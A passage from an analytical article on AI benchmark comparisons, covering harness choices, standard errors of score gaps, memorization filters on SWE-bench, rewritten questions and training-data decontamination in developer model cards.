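| Model | Terminus 2 | Developer's own harness | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.2% | 83.4% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.4% | 83.1% | +2.7 |
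| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.6% | 78.9% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 66.1% | 69.7% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.3% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4% | 66.3% | −8.1 |

Suppose nobody had run GPT-5.5 in Terminus 2, and a reader tried to estimate its score there from its 83.4% in Codex CLI. A bridge through Opus 4.8 would give 83.4 − 4.3 = 79.1%, which is within a point of the real result. A bridge through Gemini 3 Pro would give 91.5%, which is 13.3 points too high. Each score has a margin of error of two to three points, far too small to explain that miss. Bridging sometimes works, but a reader can check the estimate only against the run it was supposed to replace.

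OpenAI later published results on version 2.1. In June, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) claimed a new record on it for GPT-5.6 Sol, without naming the harness in the text. The July launch post, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), gives 88.8% for Sol and 85.6% for GPT-5.5, but no figure for Mythos Preview.

The rivals' figures in that July row come from more than one set-up. Claude Mythos 5's 88% matches a score from Anthropic's own tests, while Fable 5's 83.1% and Opus 4.8's 78.9% match the official leaderboard's runs in Claude Code. A few weeks earlier, according to The Decoder, OpenAI's chart had listed Fable 5 at 84.3%, which was Anthropic's figure. OpenAI didn't use the leaderboard's 83.4% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 led Fable 5 by 0.3 points on the leaderboard, but it leads by 2.5 points in OpenAI's table.

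The effect on a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, was larger. OpenAI's table lists Terra at 87.4%, 8.5 points ahead of Opus 4.8. In a chart by Terminal-Bench for the same version of the benchmark, Terra scores 78.4%. Opus 4.8 scores 78.9% in both the table and the chart, so only Terra's score differs.

Anthropic came closer to a matched re-run in its June card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It ran GPT-5.5 on the same computing cluster as its own models, in a small public harness called mini-SWE-agent, and measured 83%. Mythos 5 got 88% and Opus 4.8 got 82.7%. The effort settings still differed, with GPT-5.5 at xhigh and the Claude models at high. Harbor, which maintains the leaderboard, had run GPT-5.5 in the same harness at the same effort setting and got 81%, lower than Anthropic's result. Anthropic's summary table uses a higher score for GPT-5.5, 83.4% from Codex CLI.

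Anthropic was right to leave Mythos Preview's cell for version 2.1 empty, because the model's 92.1% came from runs with longer time limits. A reader comparing that score with Mythos 5's 88% would conclude that the newer model was worse at command-line work, when it had simply had much less time.

None of these later tables settles the April question on Terminal-Bench. However, OpenAI reports scores for both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model gets in turning a software flaw into a working attack. Mythos Preview scored 74.2% and GPT-5.5 47.9%. In its note on the results, OpenAI states that all models ran in the benchmark's own harness with five seeds (repeated runs), but doesn't identify who ran the Mythos models. The 26.3-point gap is much better evidence than any Terminal-Bench result that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, at least for hacking.

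### Standard errors and paired comparison

Two models can also get different scores by chance, even in a perfectly matched run. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate this uncertainty and why a comparison should use both models' results on each question, not just their total scores.

Take the gap of 5.7 points between Opus 4.7 (64.3%) and GPT-5.5 (58.6%) on the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, and suppose each model made one attempt per task under the same conditions. Tasks that both models solve, or that neither solves, contribute nothing to the gap. Let b be the share of tasks that only Opus 4.7 solves and c the share that only GPT-5.5 solves. The gap is b − c, and its standard error is

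SE = √[(b + c − (b − c)²) / n]

where n is the number of tasks. The published scores fix b − c at 0.057 but say nothing about b + c. The table gives two possibilities.

| How the successes overlap | Only Opus 4.7 solves | Only GPT-5.5 solves | Standard error | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As much as possible | 42 tasks | 0 tasks | 0.9 points | 4.0 to 7.4 points |
| Independently | 195 tasks | 153 tasks | 2.5 points | 0.7 to 10.7 points |

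If GPT-5.5 solved only tasks that Opus 4.7 also solved, the estimate of the lead is precise. If the two models succeed independently, they disagree on 348 tasks and the lead could be under a point. The actual overlap is probably between these two cases, since some tasks are hard for every model. An error above 2.5 points would require GPT-5.5 to do best on the tasks where Opus 4.7 does worst, which is possible but unlikely. A developer could show the actual overlap by publishing a results file with one line per task.

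Both intervals exclude zero, so luck alone probably doesn't explain Opus 4.7's lead. But the formula assumes matched conditions, and these two scores came from different ones. If a better harness adds five points, it will add about five points however many tasks the benchmark contains, so adding tasks shrinks the standard error without removing the bias. Buyers may trust an unmatched score too much if it has a small error bar.

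Terminal-Bench has only 89 tasks, so its standard errors are larger. With one attempt per task, the standard error of the 0.7-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview would be between 0.9 and 5.7 points under the same two assumptions. Repeated attempts, such as Anthropic's five, average out some of the luck within each task, but not the luck in which tasks the benchmark contains.

### Why developers rarely re-run rivals

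Cost is a weak reason not to re-run a competitor's model on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Vals AI, which tests many models in one harness, lists a cost per test of $1.82 for GPT-5.5 and $0.98 for Opus 4.7 on its *Terminal-Bench 2.0* leaderboard. At those prices, five attempts at all 89 tasks would cost about $810 for GPT-5.5 and $436 for Opus 4.7, and OpenAI could certainly have afforded the Opus 4.7 run.

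Newer versions of Terminal-Bench cost more to run. According to Terminal-Bench, Claude Opus 5 used 6.5 billion tokens in its leaderboard run on version 4.0, and Claude Sonnet 5 used 21.6 billion. At an illustrative average price of $1 per million tokens, those runs would cost $6,500 and $21,600. Testing several rival models on thirty benchmarks for a launch post would add up to a substantial bill. But OpenAI and Anthropic already help fund this leaderboard through grants, so they could cite its results for every model, including their own.

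Terminal-Bench now also uses three-part version numbers to help testers avoid unnecessary re-runs. A change in the first part means that the tasks or their environment have changed and testers must run the models again. A change in the second means that only the grading has changed, so they can regrade saved attempts. Old scores remain valid after a change in the third, which marks updates such as corrections to the documentation.

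Restricted access is a better excuse for not re-running a competing model, and it applied fully to Mythos Preview. A benchmark's maintainers may still be able to test both models in such cases.

Refusals complicate comparisons even when the model is on general sale. Fable 5's safeguards block some requests and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older model. This happened in 20.9% of attempts in Anthropic's Terminal-Bench test, or about 93 of 445, so Fable 5's score of 84.3% partly reflects Opus 4.8's work. The score is a fair measure of what a customer gets, but it understates what Fable 5 can do. Mythos 5's 88% gives a rough idea of the gap. OpenAI left Fable 5 out of its chart for GeneBench Pro, a test of genetic data analysis, because the model refused most of the questions. Counting the refusals as failures would have given readers little information about its skill in biology, and scoring only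 the questions it answered would have made its test easier or harder than its rivals'.

Running an unfamiliar model properly is also difficult. Anthropic couldn't reproduce the scores that the company Surge AI had reported on GDP.pdf, a test of reading long business documents, and its own runs scored lower. On BenchCAD, where a model writes code for three-dimensional parts, Anthropic found that the grader rejected some output from models like GPT-5.5 because of its style, even though the geometry was equivalent. Anthropic expects the effect to be negligible and proposed a correction to the maintainers. A tester who looked less closely, or had less reason to be fair, might have recorded those answers as failures of the model.

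Developers also know that readers will distrust a low score that a company reports for its competitor. Copying the competitor's own figure takes less work and looks more polite. Publishing the transcripts of a re-run would address that distrust better, because the competitor could then point out any mistakes.

### A common harness or each model's own

A matched re-run requires choosing a harness, which is the choice OpenAI and ARC Prize disagree about. The advantages of a developer's own harness are that it matches what customers use and that the developer can build it together with the model. For example, OpenAI updated the Codex harness alongside GPT-6 Astra.

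Public harnesses also have faults. Anthropic dropped Terminus-2 in June because of the way it waits for commands to finish. At xhigh effort, it timed out 2.7 times as often as mini-SWE-agent. Such a fault lowers scores most for models that think for a long time. When Vals AI ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Terminus-2, GPT-5.5 scored 73.2% and Opus 4.7 scored 68.5%, a gap of 4.7 points, compared with 13.3 in OpenAI's table. GPT-5.5 took over 38 minutes per test in those runs and Opus 4.7 took 11, so the time limits may have lowered GPT-5.5's score more.

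The main argument for a common harness is that it gives developers less room to tune. If every company uses its own, the score partly measures how much engineering each company put into that benchmark. Letting each developer choose its best harness after seeing the results also inflates scores. Suppose two harnesses are equally good for a model and each result has an independent random error of two points. Reporting the higher result adds about 1.1 points on average, and trying more harnesses adds more.

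A developer's own harness is also not always the best one for its model. On the official leaderboard, Gemini 3 Pro scored 8.1 points lower in Google's Gemini CLI than in Terminus 2. It was 4.1 points ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro in Terminus 2 but 4.4 points behind it in Gemini CLI, so the choice of harness reverses their order.

Switching from one shared harness to another can also change a comparison. In Terminus 2 on version 2.1, GPT-5.5 leads Opus 4.8 by 3.6 points. In Anthropic's mini-SWE-agent runs, GPT-5.5 leads by 0.3. If Harbor's 81% for GPT-5.5 is right instead, Opus 4.8 leads by 1.7. The testers, memory limits and effort settings also differed, so the harness may not account for the whole change. Anthropic seems to have had good technical reasons for switching between public harnesses, but the switch also moved the comparison in its own model's favor.

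Reporting both kinds of result, as ARC Prize does, also works here because it shows whether a lead depends on the harness. GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 on version 2.1 holds in both, at 12.1 points in Terminus 2 and 13.7 points in the developers' own tools. Artificial Analysis, which tests models independently, keeps both kinds of measurement. It announced a move to mini-SWE-agent for Terminal-Bench 4.0 in a September post that the newsletter The Code archived, and it maintains a separate index for model-harness pairs.

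### Re-tests of a developer's own older models

Developers do re-run their own older models. For the image tests in the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic gave the models more software tools and replaced the model that graded the answers, because the old grader sometimes produced badly formatted grades that lowered scores. It then re-tested all its earlier models the same way. On FigQA, a set of questions about scientific figures, Mythos Preview scored 89.0% with tools and Opus 4.6 scored 75.1%. Both models had the same tools and grader, so a reader can compare the two scores with some confidence.

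Anthropic's June card contains a stronger example of why re-testing matters. On OSWorld-Verified, a test of computer use, Anthropic had fixed a fault in a zoom tool and raised the limit on each reply from 16,000 to 128,000 tokens. When it re-ran Mythos Preview with these changes, the score rose from 79.6% to 85.4%. The new Mythos 5 scored 85.0%. Without the re-run, Anthropic would have reported a 5.4-point improvement over the older model, but under matched conditions Mythos 5 scored 0.4 points lower.

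GPT-5.5's 78.7% in the same row is still OpenAI's original figure. Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by 0.9 points in April and by 6.7 points after Anthropic's corrections, though neither model had changed. Nobody knows how much GPT-5.5 would gain from a similar review of OpenAI's test set-up, so the larger lead isn't necessarily more accurate than the smaller one.

A company that controls every part of a comparison still has to choose the test settings. On ScreenSpot-Pro, where a model has to find small buttons in screenshots, Anthropic gave each model images at the highest resolution it could accept, so Mythos 5 received sharper images than Mythos Preview. Without tools, Mythos 5 scored 87.3% and Mythos Preview scored 79.3%, and part of that gap presumably comes from the sharper images. The argument about harnesses applies here too, on a smaller scale. Anthropic's choice is reasonable because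 higher resolution is a real feature of the new model.

### Terminal-Bench 4.0

Later versions of Terminal-Bench remove some of the problems that spoiled the April comparison. For version 4.0, the maintainers first ran each task with far more time and computing power than it needed, then chose limits generous enough not to affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which the strongest models rarely reach. The maintainers also fixed 19 tasks and removed eight, two because models refused to do them. Most of the remaining errors are refusals or replies that exceed the length limit.

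Server speed should therefore matter much less than it did in version 2.0, but a model's lead on one version doesn't reliably predict its lead on the next. Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 by 4.9 points on version 2.1 and by 12.7 on the harder version 3.0, according to Terminal-Bench, with both models running in Claude Code each time.

Different testers now get fairly similar results. Anthropic reports 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra on version 4.0, and Artificial Analysis measured 60%. Anthropic's and Harbor's runs of GPT-5.5 in mini-SWE-agent also differed by about two points. That may be roughly as closely as competent testers working separately can be expected to agree.

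Artificial Analysis' *Terminal-Bench 4.0* page puts Kimi K3.1 Pro first with 67.2%, Gemini 4 Carbon second with 65.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra third with 64.1%. All three scores come from one tester, so they are much easier to compare than the April figures. But the gaps are 2.0 and 1.1 points, small enough that a second tester could easily rank the models differently.

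## Re-scoring after removing memorized problems

A matched re-run tests every model under the same conditions, but a memorized answer still counts as a success. A filter analysis estimates how much of a score depends on memorized answers by re-scoring the models without the problems suspected of being memorized. OpenAI used an early version of this method for GPT-3. The Mythos Preview card has the fullest example from April 2026, in which Anthropic applied the method to SWE-bench Pro and two related benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

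Anthropic had tried to keep all three out of its training data but did not fully succeed. In one case, the model worked out, built and tested a solution, then seemed to recall the official one at the end. Its final patch contained exactly the same helper functions as the official patch.

### How the filter works

The procedure has five steps:

1. Each model attempts every problem, usually several times, and the tester keeps the patches.
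2. An auditor, itself a Claude model, compares each patch with the gold patch and gives it a memorization probability from 0 to 1. It looks for verbatim code where a programmer could have written something else, and for distinctive comments that match. Its instructions tell it to discount overlap that any competent programmer would produce.
3. A simpler rule-based check looks for substantial copying of comments. Comments are a useful clue because they don't affect whether the code works, so two programmers rarely word them identically.
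4. If either detector flags any attempt by any of the models, the problem counts as potentially memorized, and the tester removes it for all of them.
5. The tester recalculates each model's pass rate on the remaining problems, and repeats this for thresholds across the auditor's whole range.

In symbols, let q(i) be the highest probability that the auditor gave to any model's attempt at problem i. For a threshold t, the clean subset C(t) contains every problem with q(i) ≤ t. If x(m, i) is the share of model m's attempts at problem i that pass, the model's clean-subset score is

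S(m, t) = [sum of x(m, i) over the problems in C(t)] / [number of problems in C(t)]

At t = 1 the filter removes nothing, so S is the ordinary score. Lower thresholds are stricter.

Here is an invented example with 100 problems, two models and one attempt each.

| Highest probability, q | Problems | Model A solves | Model B solves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.3 | 50 | 38 | 31 |
| Over 0.3, up to 0.7 | 30 | 22 | 17 |
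| Over 0.7 | 20 | 15 | 8 |

Thresholds of 0.7 and 0.3 give these scores:

| Threshold | Problems left | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (no filter) | 100 | 75% | 56% | 19 points |
| 0.7 | 80 | 75% | 60% | 15 points |
| 0.3 | 50 | 76% | 62% | 14 points |

Model A's score hardly changes, but its lead over Model B shrinks by four points at the first threshold, which removes the 20 most suspicious problems. A solved 75% of both those problems and the rest, while B solved 40% of them and 60% of the rest. These scores could mean that A remembered some of the answers or that it is simply better at hard problems, so its steady score doesn't rule out memorization.

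### What the published curves show

Anthropic plotted the pass rates of Mythos Preview and two older models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against the threshold. (One sentence in the card has Sonnet 4.5 instead, apparently by mistake.) Mythos Preview stays well ahead of both at every threshold on all three benchmarks. At a threshold of 0.7, which Anthropic chose to catch as many cases as possible, the filter removes 8–15% of each benchmark, and the lead over Opus 4.6 shrinks by at most 3.5 points.

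The text doesn't give the change for each benchmark, so the table below assumes the full 3.5 points for all three, which is the worst case for Mythos Preview.

| Benchmark | Problems | Lead over Opus 4.6, unfiltered | Smallest possible lead at 0.7 | Problems removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 13.1 points | 9.6 points | 40–75 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 297 | 9.5 points | 6.0 points | 24–45 |
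| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 24.4 points | 20.9 points | 58–110 |

The curves follow the same pattern as the invented example. As the filter loosens and readmits suspicious problems, Mythos Preview's pass rate stays roughly level while the older models' rates fall. Anthropic concedes that this fits with Mythos Preview having memorized some of the harder flagged problems, which the older models couldn't solve.

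The published figures also give a rough idea of how far ahead Mythos Preview was on the flagged problems. If the filter removes a share r of the benchmark,

lead on removed problems = lead on the rest + (reduction in lead) / r

In the worst case for SWE-bench Pro, Mythos Preview's lead on the suspicious problems would be 20.9 + 3.5/0.15, or 44 points, if the filter removed 15% of the problems, and 65 points if it removed 8%. Either figure is at least twice the model's lead on the other problems.

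The card first states that memorization is "not a primary explanation" for the improvement, and two pages later that it "does not explain" the improvement. The figures support the first claim, provided that the auditor catches most cases of memorization. The second claim is too strong, because part of the lead disappears when the flagged problems are removed.

The chart's bars show how many problems remain at each threshold, so readers can see roughly how much the filter removed. The contamination section omits the list of flagged problems, the auditor's error rates, its full instructions, the transcripts, and the name of the Claude model that did the auditing. It's also unclear what the rule-based check contributed to the curves. The curves include every problem at a threshold of 1.0, so they seem to use only the auditor's probabilities.

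The list would have been the most useful of these, because OpenAI could have used it to re-score GPT-5.5 on the same clean subset without running the model again. The problems are already public, so publishing the list would reveal nothing about the test, but it would reveal something about the training data. SWE-bench Pro's public tasks come from projects under copyleft licences, and a company may not want to disclose which ones its model has memorized. That could be why a developer would publish the curves but not the list, though this is speculation.

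### Whether memorization could still explain the lead

If a model still leads after the auditor removes the problems it flagged as memorized, those problems don't explain the lead. Memorized problems that the auditor missed could still explain it, and readers can use the table above to estimate how many there would have to be.

On SWE-bench Pro, a lead of 20.9 points on the remaining problems amounts to 130–141 problems. For memorization to explain the whole lead, Mythos Preview would have to have passed that many problems from memory, undetected, that it could not otherwise solve. The auditor flagged at most 110 problems, so even if every flag was correct, it would have to have missed more than half of the memorized answers. On SWE-bench Verified, it would have to have missed 35–52%, depending on how many problems the filter removed. On SWE-bench Multilingual, missing 25–41% would be enough,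 because the lead there is only 15 or 16 problems. The filter therefore gives fairly good evidence that memorization does not explain the whole lead on SWE-bench Pro, but much weaker evidence for SWE-bench Multilingual.

How much memorization the auditor misses is unknown. A model can reproduce a remembered fix with new variable names and no comments, and the patch will look original. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) similarly criticizes existing detection methods for examining the finished text and not the process that produced it. It proposes giving a model the same problem in separate sessions, assuming that a memorized answer will be the same each time and original work will vary. However, a problem with only one sensible fix will also produce the same patch every time. Anthropic could still have tried this test, because it averaged Mythos Preview's scores over five attempts at each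 problem and so had the patches it needed.

Comparing patches also misses cases where training data helped a model that didn't copy the answer. If the training data included a later version of the same software project, the model might know what the maintainers eventually named a function and where they put it. It could then write its own patch much more easily than a model that had never seen the project.

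#### False alarms

The auditor can also flag honest work, and small error rates add up because one flag is enough to remove a problem. If three models each make five attempts, the auditor judges 15 patches per problem. With a false-alarm rate of 1% per patch and independent errors, it would wrongly flag

1 − 0.99¹⁵ = 14%

of the problems, which is close to the most that Anthropic removed from any benchmark. Errors on the same problem probably go together, so the true share would be lower. Still, without an error rate nobody can tell whether a filter that removes 14% of a benchmark found a lot of memorization or almost none.

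The problems wrongly flagged as memorized are probably mostly ones that some model solved, because a patch that passes the tests usually resembles the gold patch more than one that fails. Removing them puts whichever model solves the most at a disadvantage, which makes Mythos Preview's remaining lead slightly more convincing.

Anthropic calls its method conservative for a different reason. The method also removes problems that only the older models may have memorized. This can remove some problems that Mythos Preview solved without memorization, but it rarely reduces the model's lead. An older model that remembered an answer will usually have passed the problem. If Mythos Preview passed it too, removing it leaves the difference in solved problems unchanged, and if Mythos Preview failed, removing it increases the lead.

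#### Easier and harder problems

A filter can change a comparison simply because the flagged problems are easier or harder than the rest. If a bug has an obvious one-line fix, the fix will match the gold patch whoever writes it. If the auditor flags many of these problems, the clean subset is harder than the full benchmark and every model's score falls. The stronger model's lead may grow, since two good models barely differ on easy problems.

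On Anthropic's benchmarks, the flagged problems seem to be the harder ones, at least for the older models. *BenchChecker* (2026), a paper by outside researchers, also found more memorization among hard problems. It re-scored the top ten submissions on the public leaderboards for SWE-bench Verified and Multi-SWE-bench after excluding contaminated cases. On the SWE-bench Verified problems rated at one to four hours of work, every submission lost more than 20% of its original score, compared with less than 10% on problems rated at an hour or less. Overall, scores fell by up to 11.8% on SWE-bench Verified and up to 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench.

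Problems can also be hard because they are faulty. OpenAI's later audit found faults in about a third of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks. If a hidden test requires a detail missing from the instructions, even a capable model will fail unless it remembers the gold patch, so a pass may indicate memorization. A better filter analysis would therefore compare flagged problems with unflagged ones of similar difficulty and report faulty tasks separately.

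#### An auditor from the same family

Anthropic was more careful about this elsewhere in the same card. Three models graded Mythos Preview's olympiad proofs. Two were Claude models, so Anthropic warned that the grading might favor its own model. It added that the third judge, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no issues with 58 of the 60 solutions. The memorization auditor had no such outside check, apart from the rule about comments.

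An auditor that was too lenient toward Claude's way of writing code would probably be lenient toward all three models in the published curves, since all three are Claude models. The bias would matter much more in a comparison with GPT-5.5, where the auditor might flag one company's patches but not the other's.

A simple text comparison avoids the problem. *SWE Atlas* (2026), which introduces another set of coding tests, compares each passing solution with the gold patch using Jaccard similarity, the content the two share divided by their total content. A copied patch would score near 1. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.10 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.08. Anyone with the patches can repeat this calculation, but it will also miss a copied solution that the model has thoroughly reworded. *SWE Atlas* therefore treats the result as evidence against verbatim copying, not as proof that the tests are uncontaminated.

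#### Small clean subsets

At the strictest thresholds, fewer than about 30 problems remain. With 30 problems and a pass rate of 80%, the standard error of one model's score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 30), or 7.3 percentage points. Anthropic acknowledges this noise but also relies on Mythos Preview's lead across the "entire range" of thresholds, and the results at the strict end add very little to that argument.

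The problems left at the strict end aren't necessarily the cleanest in the benchmark either. Problems that no model solved are among the most likely to remain, because a failed patch often looks nothing like the gold patch.

#### What this means for GPT-5.5

The curves leave out other companies' models, so they can't directly test the April comparison, but they do allow a crude check. If the filter removed 15% of SWE-bench Pro and Mythos Preview were counted as failing every removed problem, its score would be about 0.85 × 77.8, or 66.1%, since its pass rate on the remaining problems stays roughly level. That is still higher than GPT-5.5's 58.6% and Opus 4.7's 64.3%, which include full credit for anything those models had memorized. The memorization Anthropic detected is therefore too small to explain Mythos Preview's lead over either model, though undetected memorization and the different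 test set-ups could each explain some of it.

### Rewritten questions

Comparing patches works because a patch is long and a programmer could write it in many ways. It doesn't work when the answer is a single number or label, because every correct answer matches the reference. So Anthropic needed another method for CharXiv Reasoning, a set of questions about charts from scientific papers.

It first searched its training data for the benchmark's images and for questions with distinctive answers. It had filtered out the images, but it found most of the question-and-answer pairs in the training text. It then rewrote 100 items by hand so that the correct answer changed but the difficulty stayed about the same. For example, a rewrite might ask for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. A model that had only memorized the old answer would get the new question wrong.

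Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the rewrites than on the originals. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to Mythos Preview's CharXiv score of 86.1% without tools.

This is good evidence against large-scale recitation of answers, but 100 questions can't rule out a smaller effect. If the true scores are near 86% and the results on the two versions are independent, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of about five points, so its 95% interval extends almost ten points in each direction. Both versions of a question are probably similarly hard for a model, which would narrow the interval, but the card doesn't give the per-question results needed to calculate by how much.

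The higher scores also suggest that the rewrites were slightly easier. If a model gains d points because the rewrites are easier and loses the m points it had gained on the originals by remembering answers, its score changes by d − m. The score rises whenever d is larger than m, so all three models could have gained a few points on the originals from memorization.

Testing several models partly solves this problem. If the rewrites are easier by the same amount for models 1 and 2, the difference between their changes is

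(d − m₁) − (d − m₂) = m₂ − m₁

which no longer depends on d. The model that gained less from the rewriting relied more on memory. Anthropic shows the scores in a chart and doesn't make this calculation.

In *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration*, Hou, Jiao and colleagues (2026) study methods that stop a contaminated model from reciting answers, and they criticize researchers for judging these methods by average scores. A method can be too strong on some questions and too weak on others, and the two errors cancel in the average. The same could happen with CharXiv if memory helps on twenty originals and clearer wording helps on twenty-five rewrites.

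Rewriting a question also doesn't remove a model's familiarity with the chart. If the training data included the paper that shows and discusses the chart, the model has an advantage on both versions of the question, and comparing the scores won't reveal it.

Still, one big advantage of the method over the patch filter is that outsiders can use it on any model they can buy access to, because it needs neither the training data nor a reference solution that a model might have copied. But it requires questions that someone can rewrite without making them harder, and Anthropic omitted its MMMU-Pro scores because of that difficulty.

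### Answering without searching

BrowseComp is a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. Mythos Preview scored 86.9% on it with search tools. Some of the answers have leaked online, and Anthropic says they probably ended up in the model's training data. To estimate how many answers the model had memorized, Anthropic ran the benchmark with the tools and the model's private reasoning switched off, and the model got 24.0% right.

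Some of those responses were more than 5,000 tokens long, and in them the model worked through the possibilities from its general knowledge. Among shorter responses, 15.1% of answers were correct, which Anthropic considers "likely a better upper bound" on memorization.

Neither figure is the amount by which memorization raised the 86.9%. The model would have found many of those answers by searching anyway. For a rough estimate, suppose it remembered 15.1% of the answers and always got those questions right, and that they were no easier or harder than the others. Its success rate on the other questions would then be

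(86.9 − 15.1) / (100 − 15.1) = 84.6%

and memory would have added 2.3 points. With the higher figure of 24.0%, it would have added 4.1 points.

That is a small part of 86.9%, but Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 on this benchmark was only 3.2 points. Memory could account for most of that lead if Opus 4.6 had remembered nothing. Opus 4.6 probably remembered some answers too, and the card doesn't report the same test for it. A single extra run would have shown whether the newer model was better at searching or had just seen more leaked answers. (Mythos Preview also used about a fifth as many tokens per question, which could reflect more efficient searching or more remembered answers.)

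The 15.1% figure isn't a strict upper bound either. A model with search tools could find a web page that helps it recall something it couldn't produce unaided. Half-remembered answers also help in a search, because confirming a guess is easier than starting from nothing. Long responses don't rule out memory, since a model can write pages of deduction before giving an answer it has already seen. But some short correct answers must be ordinary knowledge or luck.

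When a benchmark allows searching, a model can also find a leaked answer during the test. On Humanity's Last Exam, Anthropic blocked known sources of answers, had Opus 4.6 read every transcript, and re-graded answers as wrong when the model was confirmed to have found them leaked. Re-grading is harsher than removing those questions, because the model loses credit for questions it might have answered correctly without the leak. It is also easier to justify than a memorization flag, because the transcript shows which page the model opened.

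### Cleaning the training data

The card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, has a section on contamination but no re-scored results. It describes what Anthropic did before the tests, when it removed benchmark material from the training data in three ways:

- It dropped documents with at least five exact copies of a benchmark's question-and-answer pairs.
- For longer test items, it compared all runs of 20 consecutive tokens and dropped documents in which more than 40% of them overlapped with a benchmark.
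- It dropped documents that contained a "canary string", an arbitrary code that some benchmark makers include so that developers can find and exclude their material.

Anthropic is unusually frank in this section about how these methods failed. On a question from AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, Opus 4.5 made a mistake in its working and ended with the sum 27,903 + 32,768. That comes to 60,671, but the model wrote 237, the correct answer to the problem. Anthropic investigated and found rephrased questions, official solutions and model-written answers still in the training data. It didn't estimate how much this material had raised the model's AIME score.

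The main limitation of data cleaning as evidence is that readers learn what the developer tried to remove but cannot tell how the remainder affected the score. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) argues that paraphrases, solution fragments, discussions and synthetic data can survive the removal of exact copies and still point a model toward the answer. Anthropic found two of these, paraphrases and model-written answers, in its own data.

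Developers of open models can have the same difficulty. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open-source models, describes a search for documents that share runs of eight tokens with any of 18 benchmarks. The search extends each match and scores the document, and the developers removed every document that scored 0.85 or higher. They say contamination is rare in all their data, but this finding applies only to close copies because, they say, the search can't find paraphrased or translated questions.

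Cleaning the training data is still worth doing, and a developer has to do it before training, when a filter analysis isn't yet possible. The Mythos Preview card was an improvement because it reported both the cleaning and an estimate of what the cleaning missed.

### What Anthropic's later cards contain

Anthropic did not continue this practice with Claude Opus 4.8. The model's May card gives a score of 69.2% on SWE-bench Pro and refers readers to the Mythos Preview card for the memorization screening. That card explains the method, but its curves don't include Opus 4.8, which came later. The Opus 4.7 announcement in April at least had a footnote saying that Opus 4.7's lead remained after the screening.

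The July card for Claude Opus 5 reports 79.2%, ten points more than Opus 4.8, but its SWE-bench section neither mentions screening for memorized problems nor refers to an earlier card. The cards for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 had described SWE-bench Pro as having no public leakage of its solutions. The Opus 5 card more accurately describes the leakage as "reduced", which makes the missing analysis more noticeable.

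The table of contents of the September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has no heading for contamination. Anthropic has also removed SWE-bench Verified from the heading of the software section, leaving the Pro, Multilingual and Multimodal versions.

A developer can partly make up for this with tests too new for a model to have memorized. Opus 5's knowledge ends in May 2026, and Anthropic tested it on mathematics questions from June and on the International Mathematical Olympiad of 15–16 July. It also used DeepSWE, a set of 113 programming tasks written from scratch. These results are easier to trust than a filtered score, because nobody has to guess what an auditor missed. But they don't show how much memorization inflates the SWE-bench Pro score in the same summary table. New tests are often small, too. The June set had 49 questions, so Opus 5's score of 90.8% has a standard error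 of about four points. Those questions may also be in the next model's training data.

Private tasks stay useful for longer than public ones. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026) presents 100 programming tasks written by experts, 76 of them private. The tasks were checked for similarity to 93 public benchmark datasets. A developer can't filter or re-score the private tasks itself, so readers have to trust the benchmark's maintainers instead.

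A new version of SWE-bench Pro repaired or retired 480 of the 731 public tasks. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the new version's locked testing procedure prevents models from looking up solutions during a test but not from memorizing them in training, because the projects and their fixes are older than the models. Frontier models now solve nearly all of the tasks, so a filter analysis of the new version would have to explain differences of only a few points. The auditor's unreported errors could be large enough to determine which model scores higher.

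## Asterisks, footnotes and missing results

Few readers see a filter analysis. When a developer doubts one of its scores, readers are more likely to find an asterisk in a table, a footnote, or a dash in place of the number.

### GPT-3's asterisks

OpenAI tried to remove benchmark material from the training data of GPT-3, a large language model. A bug left some of it in, and retraining the model would have cost too much. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues therefore estimated how much the remaining material affected GPT-3's scores. They flagged test examples that shared a run of about 13 words with the training data and re-scored the model without those examples.

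"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, puts asterisks on its results for two benchmarks. PIQA asks which of two ways of doing an everyday physical task would work. A check for overlap with the training data flagged 29% of PIQA examples, and the score was 3 percentage points lower without them. On the Winograd schemas, which ask what a pronoun in a sentence refers to, the check flagged 45%, and the score fell by 2.6% without them. The researchers inspected the matches by hand and found 132 of the Winograd problems in the training data, though in a different format from the test.

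The paper flagged 29% of the PIQA examples, and GPT-3's score dropped 3 points when they were removed. GPT-3 must therefore have scored about 10 points (3/0.29) higher on the flagged examples than on the others. Either memorization or easier questions could explain the gap. A model 25 times smaller, with much less capacity to memorize, showed a similar drop, so the researchers suspected that the flagged examples were easier. They acknowledged that they couldn't prove this and kept the asterisk.

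"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, also omits results for four language-modelling tests based on Wikipedia and for the Children's Book Test. These tests were almost entirely in the training data, so there was no reliable clean subset to score.

### Anthropic's footnote on Opus 4.7

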